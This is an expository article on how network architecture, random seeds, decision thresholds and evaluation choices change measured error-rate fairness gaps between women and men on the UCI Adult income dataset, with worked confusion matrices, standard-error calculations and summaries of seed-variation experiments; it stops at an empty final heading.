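# How network architecture, random seeds and hyperparameters change fairness results on the UCI Adult income dataset

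## The Adult dataset and the error-rate gaps measured on it

UCI Adult is a table of 48,842 records from a 1994 survey of American households. Each record describes one person, and the standard task is to predict from the other columns whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Fairness researchers train a model on the table, compare its error rates for women and men (or for racial groups), and look for procedures, called debiasing methods, that make those rates more equal. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset.

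The results in those papers are hard to compare. Two teams can run the same debiasing method on the same dataset and get different error-rate gaps between women and men because one team's network had more layers or started from a different random seed. Readers need the dataset's counts and the exact definition of the gap before they can tell how much of a reported gap is due to the method.

### What is in the table

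Barry Becker of Silicon Graphics extracted the records, keeping people over 16 who worked at least some hours each week and had an income above $100. He and Ronny Kohavi donated them in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of test datasets. The repository's *Adult* (1996) page gives the source only as the 1994 Census database, but the Census Bureau publishes several. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), each row is a respondent to the March 1994 Current Population Survey. Ding and colleagues confirmed this by matching the columns one at a time against that survey's annual supplement. They found exact matches for 13 of the 15 columns and rebuilt a slightly larger table of 49,531 rows.

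The dataset has 14 attributes besides the income label: age, type of employer, education (recorded both as a category and as a number), marital status, occupation, relationship within the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours, country of origin, and a survey weight called fnlwgt that many researchers discard. The sex column has two values and the race column has five. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues note in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) that most work reduces race to white and non-white. Deleting the sex column does not remove all information about sex, because the relationship column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife".

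The dataset's donors split it at random into a training file of 32,561 records and a test file of 16,281. The employer type, occupation or country is missing from 3,620 records. Many researchers drop these, which leaves 45,222 records, 30,162 for training and 15,060 for testing, according to the original notes in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. Dropping the incomplete records removes about 9% of the women and 6.5% of the men.

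In the whole dataset, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women are high earners, as are 25.4% of white people and 15.3% of non-white people (Barach, 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*). *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) gives the counts by sex for the cleaned records.

| Records | Women | High earners among them | Men | High earners among them |
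|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48,842 | 16,192 | 10.9% | 32,650 | 30.4% |
| 45,222 without missing values | 14,695 | 1,669 (11.4%) | 30,527 | 9,539 (31.2%) |
| Test file, 16,281 | 5,421 | 590 (10.9%) | 10,860 | 3,256 (30.0%) |

The figures in the test-file row are sums of results from a 2018 paper by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, discussed below. They match the size of the file, but a direct count from the file would be safer. The supplied test file contains only 590 high-earning women, so each one a model misses adds 0.17 percentage points to the women's miss rate, while each high-earning man it misses adds 0.03 to the men's. There are so few high-earning women partly because the $50,000 cut-off, which Ding and colleagues criticise, was at the 89th percentile of women's incomes in 1994.

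### Error rates, gaps and ways of combining them

Write $Y=1$ for a person who earned over $50,000, $\hat{Y}=1$ for a prediction that they did, and $g$ for the group. A confusion matrix sorts a group's records into true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). The false positive rate and false negative rate are then

$$FPR_g = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, g) = \frac{FP_g}{FP_g+TN_g}$$

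$$FNR_g = P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, g) = \frac{FN_g}{FN_g+TP_g}$$

and the error-rate gaps are $|FPR_{women}-FPR_{men}|$ and $|FNR_{women}-FNR_{men}|$, in percentage points.

For a worked example, take the model that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained on Adult for accuracy alone. Its two confusion matrices on the test file, one per sex, are these:

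| | Women, predicted low | Women, predicted high | Men, predicted low | Men, predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly low income | 4,711 | 120 | 6,907 | 697 |
| Truly high income | 265 | 325 | 1,194 | 2,062 |

The women's FPR is 120 / 4,831, or 2.5%, and the men's is 697 / 7,604, or 9.2%, so the FPR gap is 6.7 points. The women's FNR is 265 / 590, or 44.9%, and the men's is 1,194 / 3,256, or 36.7%, so the FNR gap is 8.2 points. Both gaps mean that the model predicts high incomes less often for women than for men with the same true income.

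Overall accuracy would not show this. The model classifies 92.9% of the women correctly and only 82.6% of the men, because so few women are high earners that missing nearly half of them barely lowers accuracy for women.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the two criteria that most papers now use. A model satisfies equalized odds if its predictions are independent of the group given the true outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that both gaps are zero. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates. Since the true positive rate is $1-FNR$, the equal opportunity gap has the same size as the FNR gap.

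Demographic parity is an older criterion that ignores true income and compares the share of each group predicted to earn over $50,000. Here the shares are 8.2% for women and 25.4% for men, a gap of 17.2 points. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups' true outcomes differ. They differ in Adult, so a model that made no mistakes on the test file would have an equalized odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 19.1 points.

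Papers often squeeze the FPR and FNR gaps into one "equalized odds gap", and there is no agreement on how. The same model gets these numbers:

| Version | Where it occurs | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two gaps | Fairlearn's default; an option in AIF360 | 8.2 |
| Mean of the two gaps | An option in Fairlearn and AIF360 | 7.5 |
| Sum of the two gaps | Le Quy and colleagues | 14.9 |

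Fairlearn and AIF360 are the two best-known Python packages for measuring fairness. AIF360 offers a metric that averages the differences in false positive rate and true positive rate without taking absolute values, so differences of opposite sign cancel. In a GitHub discussion of Fairlearn's code, one contributor was "very surprised" that AIF360 allows this, and in April 2024 a user complained in AIF360's *Issues* list that the package wrongly presents the number as a relaxation of equalized odds.

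Papers do not always state which version of the equalized odds gap they report. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of debiasing methods, reports an average equalized odds gap of 14.16 points between the sexes for an ordinary network on Adult, and an average equal opportunity gap of 7.93. It defines equalized odds but does not state how it combines the TPR and FPR gaps. The 14.16 is probably their sum, because subtracting the equal opportunity gap, which is the TPR gap, leaves 6.23, close to the FPR gap in the worked example. A reader who compared 14.16 with a Fairlearn default of 8.2 would wrongly conclude that one model was nearly twice as unfair as the other.

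### What a researcher chooses when training a model

The worked example uses a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

A multilayer network puts layers of units between the input and the score. Each unit takes a weighted sum and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without activation functions, the layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and the network could do no more than logistic regression. Han and colleagues use a fairly typical network for Adult. They turn each categorical column into a set of yes-or-no columns, which makes 101 inputs, and use two layers of 256 units each. This network has roughly 92,000 adjustable weights, compared with 102 for a logistic regression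 on the same inputs.

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, one batch of records at a time, to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's scores move away from the true labels. The random seed determines the starting weights, the order of the records and, in some code, the split between training and test data. Changing only the seed usually produces different weights and somewhat different predictions.

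Weight decay and dropout are two common forms of regularisation, which keeps a network from memorising its training records. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the units at each step, so that the output cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Han and colleagues set weight decay to zero. Their appendix gives the initial learning rate (the size of each adjustment) as 0.001 in the text and 0.01 in a table, so it is unclear from the appendix which value they used.

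The model predicts a high income when its score is above the decision threshold, usually 0.5. Raising the threshold makes the model predict fewer high incomes, so FPR falls and FNR rises in both groups. These rates rarely change by the same amount in both groups, so a researcher can change the gaps without retraining the model.

### The main types of debiasing method

Han and colleagues sort the methods that act during training into three families. A gap penalty adds a smooth version of the gap to the loss. An independence penalty adds a measure of how strongly the scores depend on group membership, whatever form the dependence takes. Adversarial training adds a second model, the adversary, which predicts the group from the first model's output, and adjusts the first model to make those predictions worse. In each family, a control parameter sets the weight of fairness against accuracy.

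Threshold adjustment does not change the trained model. Hardt and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each group. This is enough for equal opportunity, but equalized odds may require choosing at random between thresholds for some people. Each person's group must be known at prediction time. Other methods alter the data before training, such as the learned "fair representations" that Ding and colleagues name as a standard baseline.

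### The 2018 adversarial debiasing table

Zhang and colleagues put adversarial training into a form that works with any model trained by gradients, that is, by following the direction in which the loss changes fastest. If $L_P$ is the loss of the income predictor, $L_A$ the loss of the adversary and $W$ the predictor's weights, they adjust $W$ according to

$$\nabla_W L_P - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A$$

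Updating the weights with $\nabla_W L_P$ alone would be ordinary training. Subtracting its projection onto $\nabla_W L_A$ removes the part of the step that would change the adversary's loss, so that learning to predict income never helps the adversary. The term with $\alpha$, the control parameter, raises the adversary's loss. When the goal is equalized odds, the adversary receives the true income label along with the predictor's output, so the output helps the adversary only if it contains information about sex that the true label does not.

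On Adult they used logistic regression as the predictor, kept every column except fnlwgt, and trained the model twice, once with debiasing and once without. They printed their rates beside those of an earlier adversarial method by Beutel and colleagues (2017):

| Model | FPR, women | FPR, men | FNR, women | FNR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beutel and colleagues, without debiasing | 18.75% | 12.00% | 6.51% | 18.28% |
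| Beutel and colleagues, with debiasing | 3.08% | 17.78% | 8.22% | 15.20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, without debiasing | 2.48% | 9.17% | 44.92% | 36.67% |
| Zhang and colleagues, with debiasing | 6.47% | 7.01% | 44.58% | 43.49% |

For Zhang and colleagues' own model, a simple predictor, the FPR gap fell from 6.7 points to 0.5 and the FNR gap from 8.2 to 1.1, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Their table has no error bars, but they report in the text that neither remaining gap is statistically significant (p = 0.25 for FPR and 0.62 for FNR).

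The published confusion matrices show how the gaps closed. The model missed 265 high-earning women before debiasing and 263 after. It missed 1,194 high-earning men before and 1,416 after, so the FNR gap closed because the model got worse for men. False positives rose from 120 to 313 among women and fell from 697 to 533 among men.

Debiasing also changed how often a prediction of high income was correct, which the table does not show. The share fell from 73% to 51% for women and rose from 75% to 78% for men. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that some shift of this kind is unavoidable. For any yes-or-no classifier, a weighted sum of the gaps between groups in error rates and in how reliable a prediction is equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by how much more common one group is among high earners than among low earners. That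 last quantity is fixed by the data, so if the error stays the same, debiasing can only move the total from one kind of gap to another, and if the error grows, so does the total. Putting the 2018 matrices into their formula gives a total about 9% larger after debiasing.

The table reports one training run per condition, so nobody can tell whether another seed would have left an FNR gap of 1 point or 4. The predictor has no hidden layers, and Zhang and colleagues list as an open question whether more complex predictors need more complex adversaries. They also write that the algorithm at first got stuck in local minima, often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, until they let $\alpha$ grow during training. They warn that the wrong hyperparameters make it diverge quickly. The table shows only the run that worked, so a reader cannot tell how many others failed or whether the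 test file was used to choose the settings. It also leaves out a simpler alternative, which is to give women and men different thresholds in the undebiased model and see how far the gaps close for the same 1.5-point loss of accuracy.

The comparison with Beutel and colleagues is the weakest part, because whether their method helped depends on which summary is used. Their FNR gap fell from 11.8 points to 7.0, an improvement on equal opportunity, which Zhang and colleagues say the method was designed for. But their FPR gap rose from 6.8 to 14.7, so the larger of the two gaps increased, and so did the mean of the two. AIF360's signed mean would go from 9.3 to −3.9, which would look like an improvement because the two differences have opposite signs after debiasing and partly cancel.

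The two baselines also differ before any debiasing, with women having the higher FPR in one and men in the other. One misses 6.5% of high-earning women and the other 44.9%, a difference of 38 points, which is more than twice the largest gap between women and men in the table. Different thresholds, data preparation or architecture could each be responsible, but the table doesn't show which.

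## How much the gaps vary through the test sample alone

The rates in the 2018 adversarial debiasing table were calculated from the 16,281 people in the test file. The same trained model would have had different rates on another random draw of people. The group counts alone are enough to estimate how much the rates would vary, without training any more models.

### The standard error of a gap

Suppose a model would miss a share $p$ of all high-earning women in the population behind the dataset. If the test file holds $n$ of them, the share it misses there has a standard error, or typical distance from $p$ over repeated draws, of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The women and the men are separate samples, so their variances add:

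$$SE_{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{n_w} + \frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}}$$

In the undebiased model of Zhang and colleagues, the standard error of the FNR is 2.05 points for women and 0.84 points for men, which gives the gap a standard error of 2.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.3 points, to each side of the gap. The table shows the same calculation for all four gaps, each measured as the higher rate minus the lower.

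| Gap | Women | Men | Size | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR, without debiasing | 44.9% of 590 | 36.7% of 3,256 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 3.9 to 12.6 |
| FNR, with debiasing | 44.6% of 590 | 43.5% of 3,256 | 1.1 | 2.2 | −3.3 to 5.4 |
| FPR, without debiasing | 2.5% of 4,831 | 9.2% of 7,604 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 5.9 to 7.5 |
| FPR, with debiasing | 6.5% of 4,831 | 7.0% of 7,604 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.4 |

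The FNR gap is about five times as noisy as the FPR gap, partly because the test sample has few high earners and partly because the FNR is closer to one half, where $p(1-p)$ is largest. The 590 high-earning women account for 85% of the FNR gap's variance. Adding any number of high-earning men to the sample would reduce the standard error only from 2.2 points to about 2.0.

Both intervals after debiasing include zero. For the FPR gap, this is fairly good evidence that any remaining gap is small, since the interval ends at 1.4 points. For the FNR gap, the evidence is much weaker, because a true gap of 5 points would also fit the data.

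The formula assumes that people were sampled independently. Adult comes from a household survey and includes some married couples, so the true error may be a little larger. Otherwise, such formulas work well on a dataset this size. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) checked one on Adult against the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples people from the data with replacement and recomputes the statistic. For disparate impact, the women's rate of positive outcomes divided by the men's, the formula gave an interval of 0.349 to 0.384, and 1,000 bootstrap resamples gave 0.349 to 0.385.

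### Tests that adapt to group size

The normal approximation fails for small groups. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) therefore use it only when each of four cells, defined by group membership and prediction, has at least 30 people. Otherwise, they start with a flat prior over the four cell probabilities, update it with the counts, and draw many possible gaps from the updated distribution. They reject equality if the middle 95% of those draws excludes zero.

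One study tested this approach on 20 random splits of Adult, mostly for demographic parity, and compared it with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 points. The fixed cut-off flagged small groups whose intervals included zero and did not flag large groups with clear gaps of less than 10 points. For one group, the results of both approaches depended on the split.

Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), includes the test in a wider case against judging fairness by one number and a threshold. Some groups fall in a "no-power zone", where even the most extreme disparity could not reach significance. For example, if a model gives 90% of the population a negative prediction, the test cannot find a group of fewer than 35 people disadvantaged, even if all of them get negative predictions.

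For women and men on Adult's own test file, the adaptive part changes nothing. The smallest cell in the FNR comparison has 263 people, so the rule selects the normal approximation, and the result is essentially the test that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2018. The adaptive part starts to matter when researchers group people by sex, race and age together.

### Why absolute gaps are too large near zero

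Most papers report the size of a gap without its sign. If the true gap is zero, positive and negative sampling errors cancel on average, but their absolute values do not. For a normally distributed error with standard error $\sigma$, the expected absolute gap is

$$E|\hat{G}| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

With $\sigma$ at 2.2 points, this is 1.8 points. A model with perfectly equal miss rates should therefore be expected to show an FNR gap of about 1.8 points on Adult's test file. Smaller test sets make this worse:

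| Test set | High-earning women | Standard error of the FNR gap | Expected absolute gap if the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 15% of the records | about 265 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| The supplied test file | 590 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Every record once, by cross-validation | about 1,770 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The bias shrinks quickly as the true gap grows, from about 0.4 points at a true gap of 2.2 points to under 0.05 at 4.4. A baseline with a gap of 8 points has practically no bias, while a well-debiased model has nearly the full bias, so subtracting one absolute gap from the other makes a good debiasing method look less effective than it is.

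*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) compares two models on simulated data. One model has no true gap and the other has a true gap of 5 points, and each test sample has 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other. The model with no true gap has a measured gap of 1.99 points on average, so the measured difference between the models is about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten independent test samples reduces the spread of the estimate to 32% of its single-sample size but does not change the bias. In 2,000 simulated audits of this setting, nominal 95% intervals from the usual percentile bootstrap contained the true difference only 12% of the time.

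The same goes for averaging absolute gaps over seeds. Averaging the signed gaps and then taking the absolute value is better, because it at least lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

With more than two groups, researchers often report the highest rate minus the lowest, or some measure of spread. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries and found all of them biased upward, some by proof and the rest by simulation. The ordinary bootstrap increases the bias because the rates it resamples already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds more. In a simulation with 100 groups and identical true performance, the usual 95% intervals for the variance between groups never covered the true value of zero in 1,000 trials. A version that subtracts both the original noise and the noise from resampling covered it more than 99% of the time.

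On Adult, Lum and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees and compared true positive rates across five races and eight age groups. Their intervals for the variance between groups excluded zero before correcting for sampling noise and included it afterward. The uncorrected result isn't evidence of a disparity, because a variance computed from noisy rates is almost always positive, even if the true rates are equal. The corrected result doesn't establish that the rates are equal either, because some groups were very small. People over 85 made up only 0.1% of the test set, too few for any method to reveal much about their true positive rate.

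### What picking the best run does

If ten runs of one method differ only by chance and their gaps are normally distributed, the lowest gap is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The figure is 1.16 for five runs, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, a researcher who compares the best of ten debiased runs with a single baseline run will report an average improvement of about 1.5 points even when the debiasing method has no effect.

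The arithmetic changes when the true gap is near zero, because an absolute gap cannot be negative. If ten runs each have a true gap of zero, their measured absolute gaps average 0.80 standard deviations, and the smallest of the ten averages about 0.12. Picking the run with the smallest gap therefore makes the model look almost perfectly fair.

When a researcher picks the best of several runs, the size of the resulting bias depends on the standard deviation across those runs. Runs tested on one fixed file share the same people, so most of the 2.2 points of sampling error shifts their gaps together and adds little to the differences between them. If each run is instead tested on its own random third of the records, the random split alone gives the FNR gap a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 points, and the best of ten runs looks 2.8 points better than average. The other 1.3 points of error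 ($1.8^2 + 1.3^2 \approx 2.2^2$) come from the whole dataset being one sample of Americans, and re-splitting cannot reveal them. Choosing the run on separate validation records and then testing only that run removes the bias from picking the best one.

### Where the variation in a reported gap comes from

| Source | How to see it | How to shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Test sample | The formula above, or resampling the test people | Test on more people |
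| Training sample | Retrain on other records | Average over training samples |
| Seed | Retrain with other seeds | Average over seeds |
| Configuration | Retrain with other settings | Average over settings, or fix them in advance |

Many papers report a mean and standard deviation over several seeds, all evaluated on the same test file. That standard deviation contains nothing about the choice of test people. To see why, take one group's error rate, averaged over $n_s$ seeds and $n$ test people, with the training data held fixed. Its variance is

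$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{seed}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{person}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{seed \times person}}{n_s\,n}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{seed}$ reflects seeds that give better or worse results overall, and $\sigma^2_{person}$ reflects people who are easy or hard to classify whatever the seed. The last term covers people whom the model classifies correctly with some seeds but not others. Using more seeds shrinks every term except $\sigma^2_{person}$. If the errors of any two seeds on the same people had a correlation of 0.9, infinitely many seeds would reduce the FNR gap's standard error only from 2.2 points to 2.1. The ± 0.3 in an entry such as "1.2 ± 0.3 over ten seeds" would therefore leave out about two points of uncertainty from the test sample.

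*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies this decomposition to reinforcement learning, with game maps in place of people and an extra term for agents that behave differently each time they play the same map. An ordinary classifier needs no such term. The paper also gives a formula for the number of seeds needed to detect a difference, but the formula doesn't account for how hard each map is for all seeds, so its result applies only to the maps tested.

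Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same point about language models with an example. One model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Both give the same answers every time, so repeated runs show no variation. But each score has a standard error of 5 questions, so a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

A small test set also makes seeds look more different, because for a single seed the last term is divided only by $n$. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) used several datasets, including Adult. Communities & Crime was the only one where the error-rate gap varied between seeds by about as much as the debiasing method changed it. That dataset had 400 test rows and between 38 and 151 positives in one of the groups.

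### Comparing two models on the same people

Two models tested on the same file face the same hard cases, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Treating them as if they had seen different people throws this information away. The paired approach counts the people on whom they disagree. If the baseline alone misses $b$ of the $n$ high-earning women and the debiased model alone misses $c$, then the women's FNR falls by $(b-c)/n$, with variance

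$$\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}{n^2}$$

Women missed by both models, or by neither, drop out of the change. The fewer people whose prediction switches, the more precise the comparison.

In the 2018 experiment, debiasing cut the FNR gap by about 7 points. If the two gaps came from separate sets of people, the standard error of that change would be 3.1 points and the confidence interval would run from 1 to 13. Zhang and colleagues tested both models on the same people, but they published only a confusion matrix for each model, which doesn't show whose predictions changed. The 265 high-earning women whom the baseline missed and the 263 whom the debiased model missed could be almost the same people or entirely different ones. Depending on the overlap among women and men, the standard error could be from 0.5 to 4.2 points. For example, if predictions changed for 60 women and 400 men, it would be 1.4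 points, and the interval would run from about 4 to 10. Individual predictions from both models would be enough to calculate the actual standard error.

According to Wang, two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval must typically differ by 11 points to reach significance if the analyst treats the samples as separate. Pairing the samples lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

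Pairing can make the difference between two absolute gaps noisier. Ceross and Zhu show that this happens when debiasing reverses the direction of a gap, as it did with the FPR gap of Beutel and colleagues, and the two signed gaps are positively correlated. Comparing signed gaps avoids this problem too.

### Resampling seeds and people together

Most bootstrap intervals for fairness cover the test sample only. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), for example, redrew the test people 5,000 times with the fitted models held fixed, and its appendix states that the intervals therefore leave out retraining. To cover both, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, proposed a bootstrap with two levels. Applied to a debiasing method and a baseline on Adult, it works as follows:

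1. Save every trained model's prediction for every test person.
2. Draw seeds with replacement, as many as there were originally. If the two methods share seeds, use the same draw for both; if they have different architectures, draw seeds separately for each.
3. Draw test people with replacement, and use the same people for both methods.
4. Compute each method's signed gap, averaged over the drawn seeds, and subtract.
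5. Repeat 1,000 times or more and take the middle 95% of the differences.

For error-rate gaps, it makes sense to do step 3 separately within each combination of sex and true income, so that every draw contains 590 high-earning women. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) stratifies its fairness intervals this way.

Resampling only the seeds or only the test examples can change the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with each of two procedures meant to reduce gender bias, and measured the bias on sentences about 60 occupations. The p-value for the difference between the procedures was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

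The method's proof covers averages, including error rates and signed gaps when the group counts are fixed, but not absolute gaps near zero. The method also needs a fair number of seeds. With three seeds, resampling recovers on average only two thirds of the variance between them, and with ten it recovers nine tenths.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) uses two-level intervals on Adult, with ten seeds and 1,000 draws, stratified by outcome and sex. Each seed also makes a new split of the records, with 15% for testing. Smola and Smola note that all the splits reuse the same rows, so the intervals are conditional on this dataset.

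Smola and Smola's results also depend on the order of averaging. They fitted a decision rule with equal error rates for women and men, and measured its unfairness on the test rows as a multiple of the theoretical minimum for a rule that predicts equally well. This ratio was 1.09 when they pooled the ten seeds' rules before computing the gaps, and 1.17 when they computed the gaps for each seed and then averaged them. The second figure is higher because noise pushes each seed's absolute gaps upward. The p-value for exceeding the minimum was 0.11 with pooling and 0.045 with averaging. They disclose that they chose pooling after seeing the figures, so the 0.11 deserves less weight than if they had chosen it in advance.

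## Experiments that repeat training with different seeds

Measuring how the seed affects the fairness gap requires retraining the same model with different seeds, because the effect can't be calculated from group counts. Several teams have done this on Adult, but the experiments that best separate the causes of the variation used other datasets.

### Repeated baseline runs on Adult

Han and colleagues trained their ordinary two-layer network ten times, each time with a new seed and a new split between training and test records. The table shows their results for women and men, in percentage points. The last column, calculated separately, gives the standard deviation expected if only the people in the test set changed. This calculation assumes that each test set is a random fifth of the 45,222 complete records and uses the error rates from the 2018 worked example.

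| Measure | Mean over ten runs | Standard deviation | Expected from the test people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Demographic parity gap | 16.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 7.93 | 2.88 | 2.6 |
| Equalized odds gap | 14.16 | 3.12 | 2.7 |

The last two columns nearly agree, so most of the spread could come from which 330 or so high-earning women landed in the test set, and little from the seed. This agreement depends on the assumption that each test set holds a fifth of the records. If each held 30%, the expected figures would be about a quarter lower. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the true value behind the 2.88 could be anywhere from 2.0 to 5.3. Because the split and the seed changed together, these runs can't show how much each contributed.

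The equal opportunity gap between racial groups was about as noisy, at 8.81 ± 2.93. On ACSIncome, a newer census task that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult, the gap between the sexes was 1.75 ± 0.41. This version of ACSIncome has 195,665 people, 41% of them high earners, so each test set contains far more high-earning women than Adult's does.

In *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020), Savani and colleagues report training a network with ten layers of 32 units on Adult from ten seeds, changing nothing else. Accuracy was 85.5 ± 0.2%. Women's true positive rate was 8.2 ± 1.7 points lower than men's, and their rate of positive predictions, which demographic parity compares, was 19.8 ± 1.1 points lower. With a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the highest and lowest of ten runs are typically about 5 points apart.

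Savani and colleagues conclude that bias varies between seeds by an order of magnitude more than accuracy does. On Adult the ratio is between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on the fairness measure. They attribute this to the many local minima of a neural network, which can have similar accuracy but different amounts of bias. A simpler explanation for much of the ratio is that the true positive rate gap depends mostly on a few hundred women, so almost any source of noise will affect it more than it affects accuracy. In the table above, the choice of test people alone gives a ratio of about 8. The standard deviation of 1.7 points is better evidence of a seed effect than the ratio is.

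If the spread is 1.7 points from the seed alone and 2.9 from the seed and split together, subtracting their squares and taking the square root gives about 2.3 points for the split. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different networks, but it suggests that on Adult a new split changes the FNR gap somewhat more than a new seed does.

A standard deviation of 1.7 points across seeds can hide a real difference between two methods in a small experiment. With three independent seeds per method, the 95% interval for the difference extends 3.9 points either way. With ten seeds per method, it extends 1.6 points. These intervals don't include test-sample error.

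The sign of a gap can also depend on the seed. On a Portuguese bank's marketing data, with customers grouped by age, Savani and colleagues found a true positive rate difference of −0.9 ± 5.1 points. Some seeds therefore favoured one age group and some the other. Reporting absolute gaps would have made the model look moderately unfair with every seed.

### When the threshold moves with the seed

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* reports results for each seed on a harder version of Adult, with half of the high-earning women removed. For the model without debiasing, the AUROC (the probability that the model scores a random high earner above a random low earner) was 0.89 with all three seeds. The demographic parity gap was 42, 36 and 40 points, and the equalized odds gap was 30, 27 and 27 points.

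Some of this variation comes from the decision threshold. Each run used its own threshold, tuned on validation records, which averaged 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.02. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the standard deviation of the demographic parity gap fell from 3 points to 1, but that of the equalized odds gap rose from 2 to 3. The threshold also affected the gaps much more than the seed did. Moving it from the tuned value to 0.5 lowered the average demographic parity gap from 40 points to 24 and raised the average equalized odds gap from 28 to 39.

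Three seeds were enough to show that one debiasing method widened the equalized odds gap. When the method removed as much information about sex as it could from the network's internal representation, the gap was between 37 and 43 points, larger than in any baseline run. A second method removes that information separately among high and low earners, but its figures are unusable because two tables contradict each other. The table of individual seeds gives gaps of 41, 41 and 48 points, while the main table gives an average of 8.

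### Initial weights or the order of the data

A seed usually fixes several random draws at once. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the initial weights from the order of the training data by setting one seed just before the code built the network and another just before it first shuffled the data. They could then change either one while keeping the other fixed.

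Their main experiment used ACSIncome records from California in 2018. The network had one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, with the data in a new random order each time. The split into training, validation and test records stayed the same throughout. They measured fairness by the mean of the gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate between women and men. They trained 50 networks with different initial weights and data orders, 50 with only the data order changed, and 50 with only the initial weights changed. The fairness gap at epoch 300 varied widely when both changed, about as widely when only the data order changed, and much less when only the initial weights changed.

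They also tracked the gap from epoch 100, when accuracy had levelled off, to epoch 300. They calculated the correlation between the two series of gaps for every pair of runs, then averaged over the pairs. In the table below, ACSEmployment is a census task in which the model predicts who has a job, and CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the model predicts who is smiling.

| Setting | Same order, different weights | Same weights, different order |
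|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, standard settings | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| ACSEmployment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| ACSIncome, batches of 16 instead of 128 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| ACSIncome, learning rate 0.01 instead of 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| ACSIncome, two hidden layers of 2,048 and 64 units | 0.92 | 0.00 |

Two networks that saw the training data in the same order had fairness gaps that rose and fell together, even though they started from different weights. The gaps were unrelated when the order differed, even for networks with identical starting weights. If each run's gap is the sum of independent parts due to the order and the weights, a correlation of 0.94 means that the order accounts for 94% of the variation over these epochs. Dropout weakened the pattern somewhat.

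Batch order matters because the most recent batches have an outsized effect. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from different epochs of 50 runs and trained them all on the same sequence of batches. The checkpoints' fairness gaps moved closer together as the shared sequence got longer. After one epoch of 1,070 batches, the spread was much smaller, regardless of the earlier training.

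They could also change the gap deliberately by reordering the records, without adding or removing any. In one extra epoch, they put batches with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women at the end. This reduced the gap about as much as two standard debiasing methods did. When they used one high-earning woman for every three low-earning women instead, the gap became larger than the baseline's. An ordinary random shuffle changes the gap in the same way, but by less, depending on whose records are in the last batches.

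### Why high-earning women are affected most

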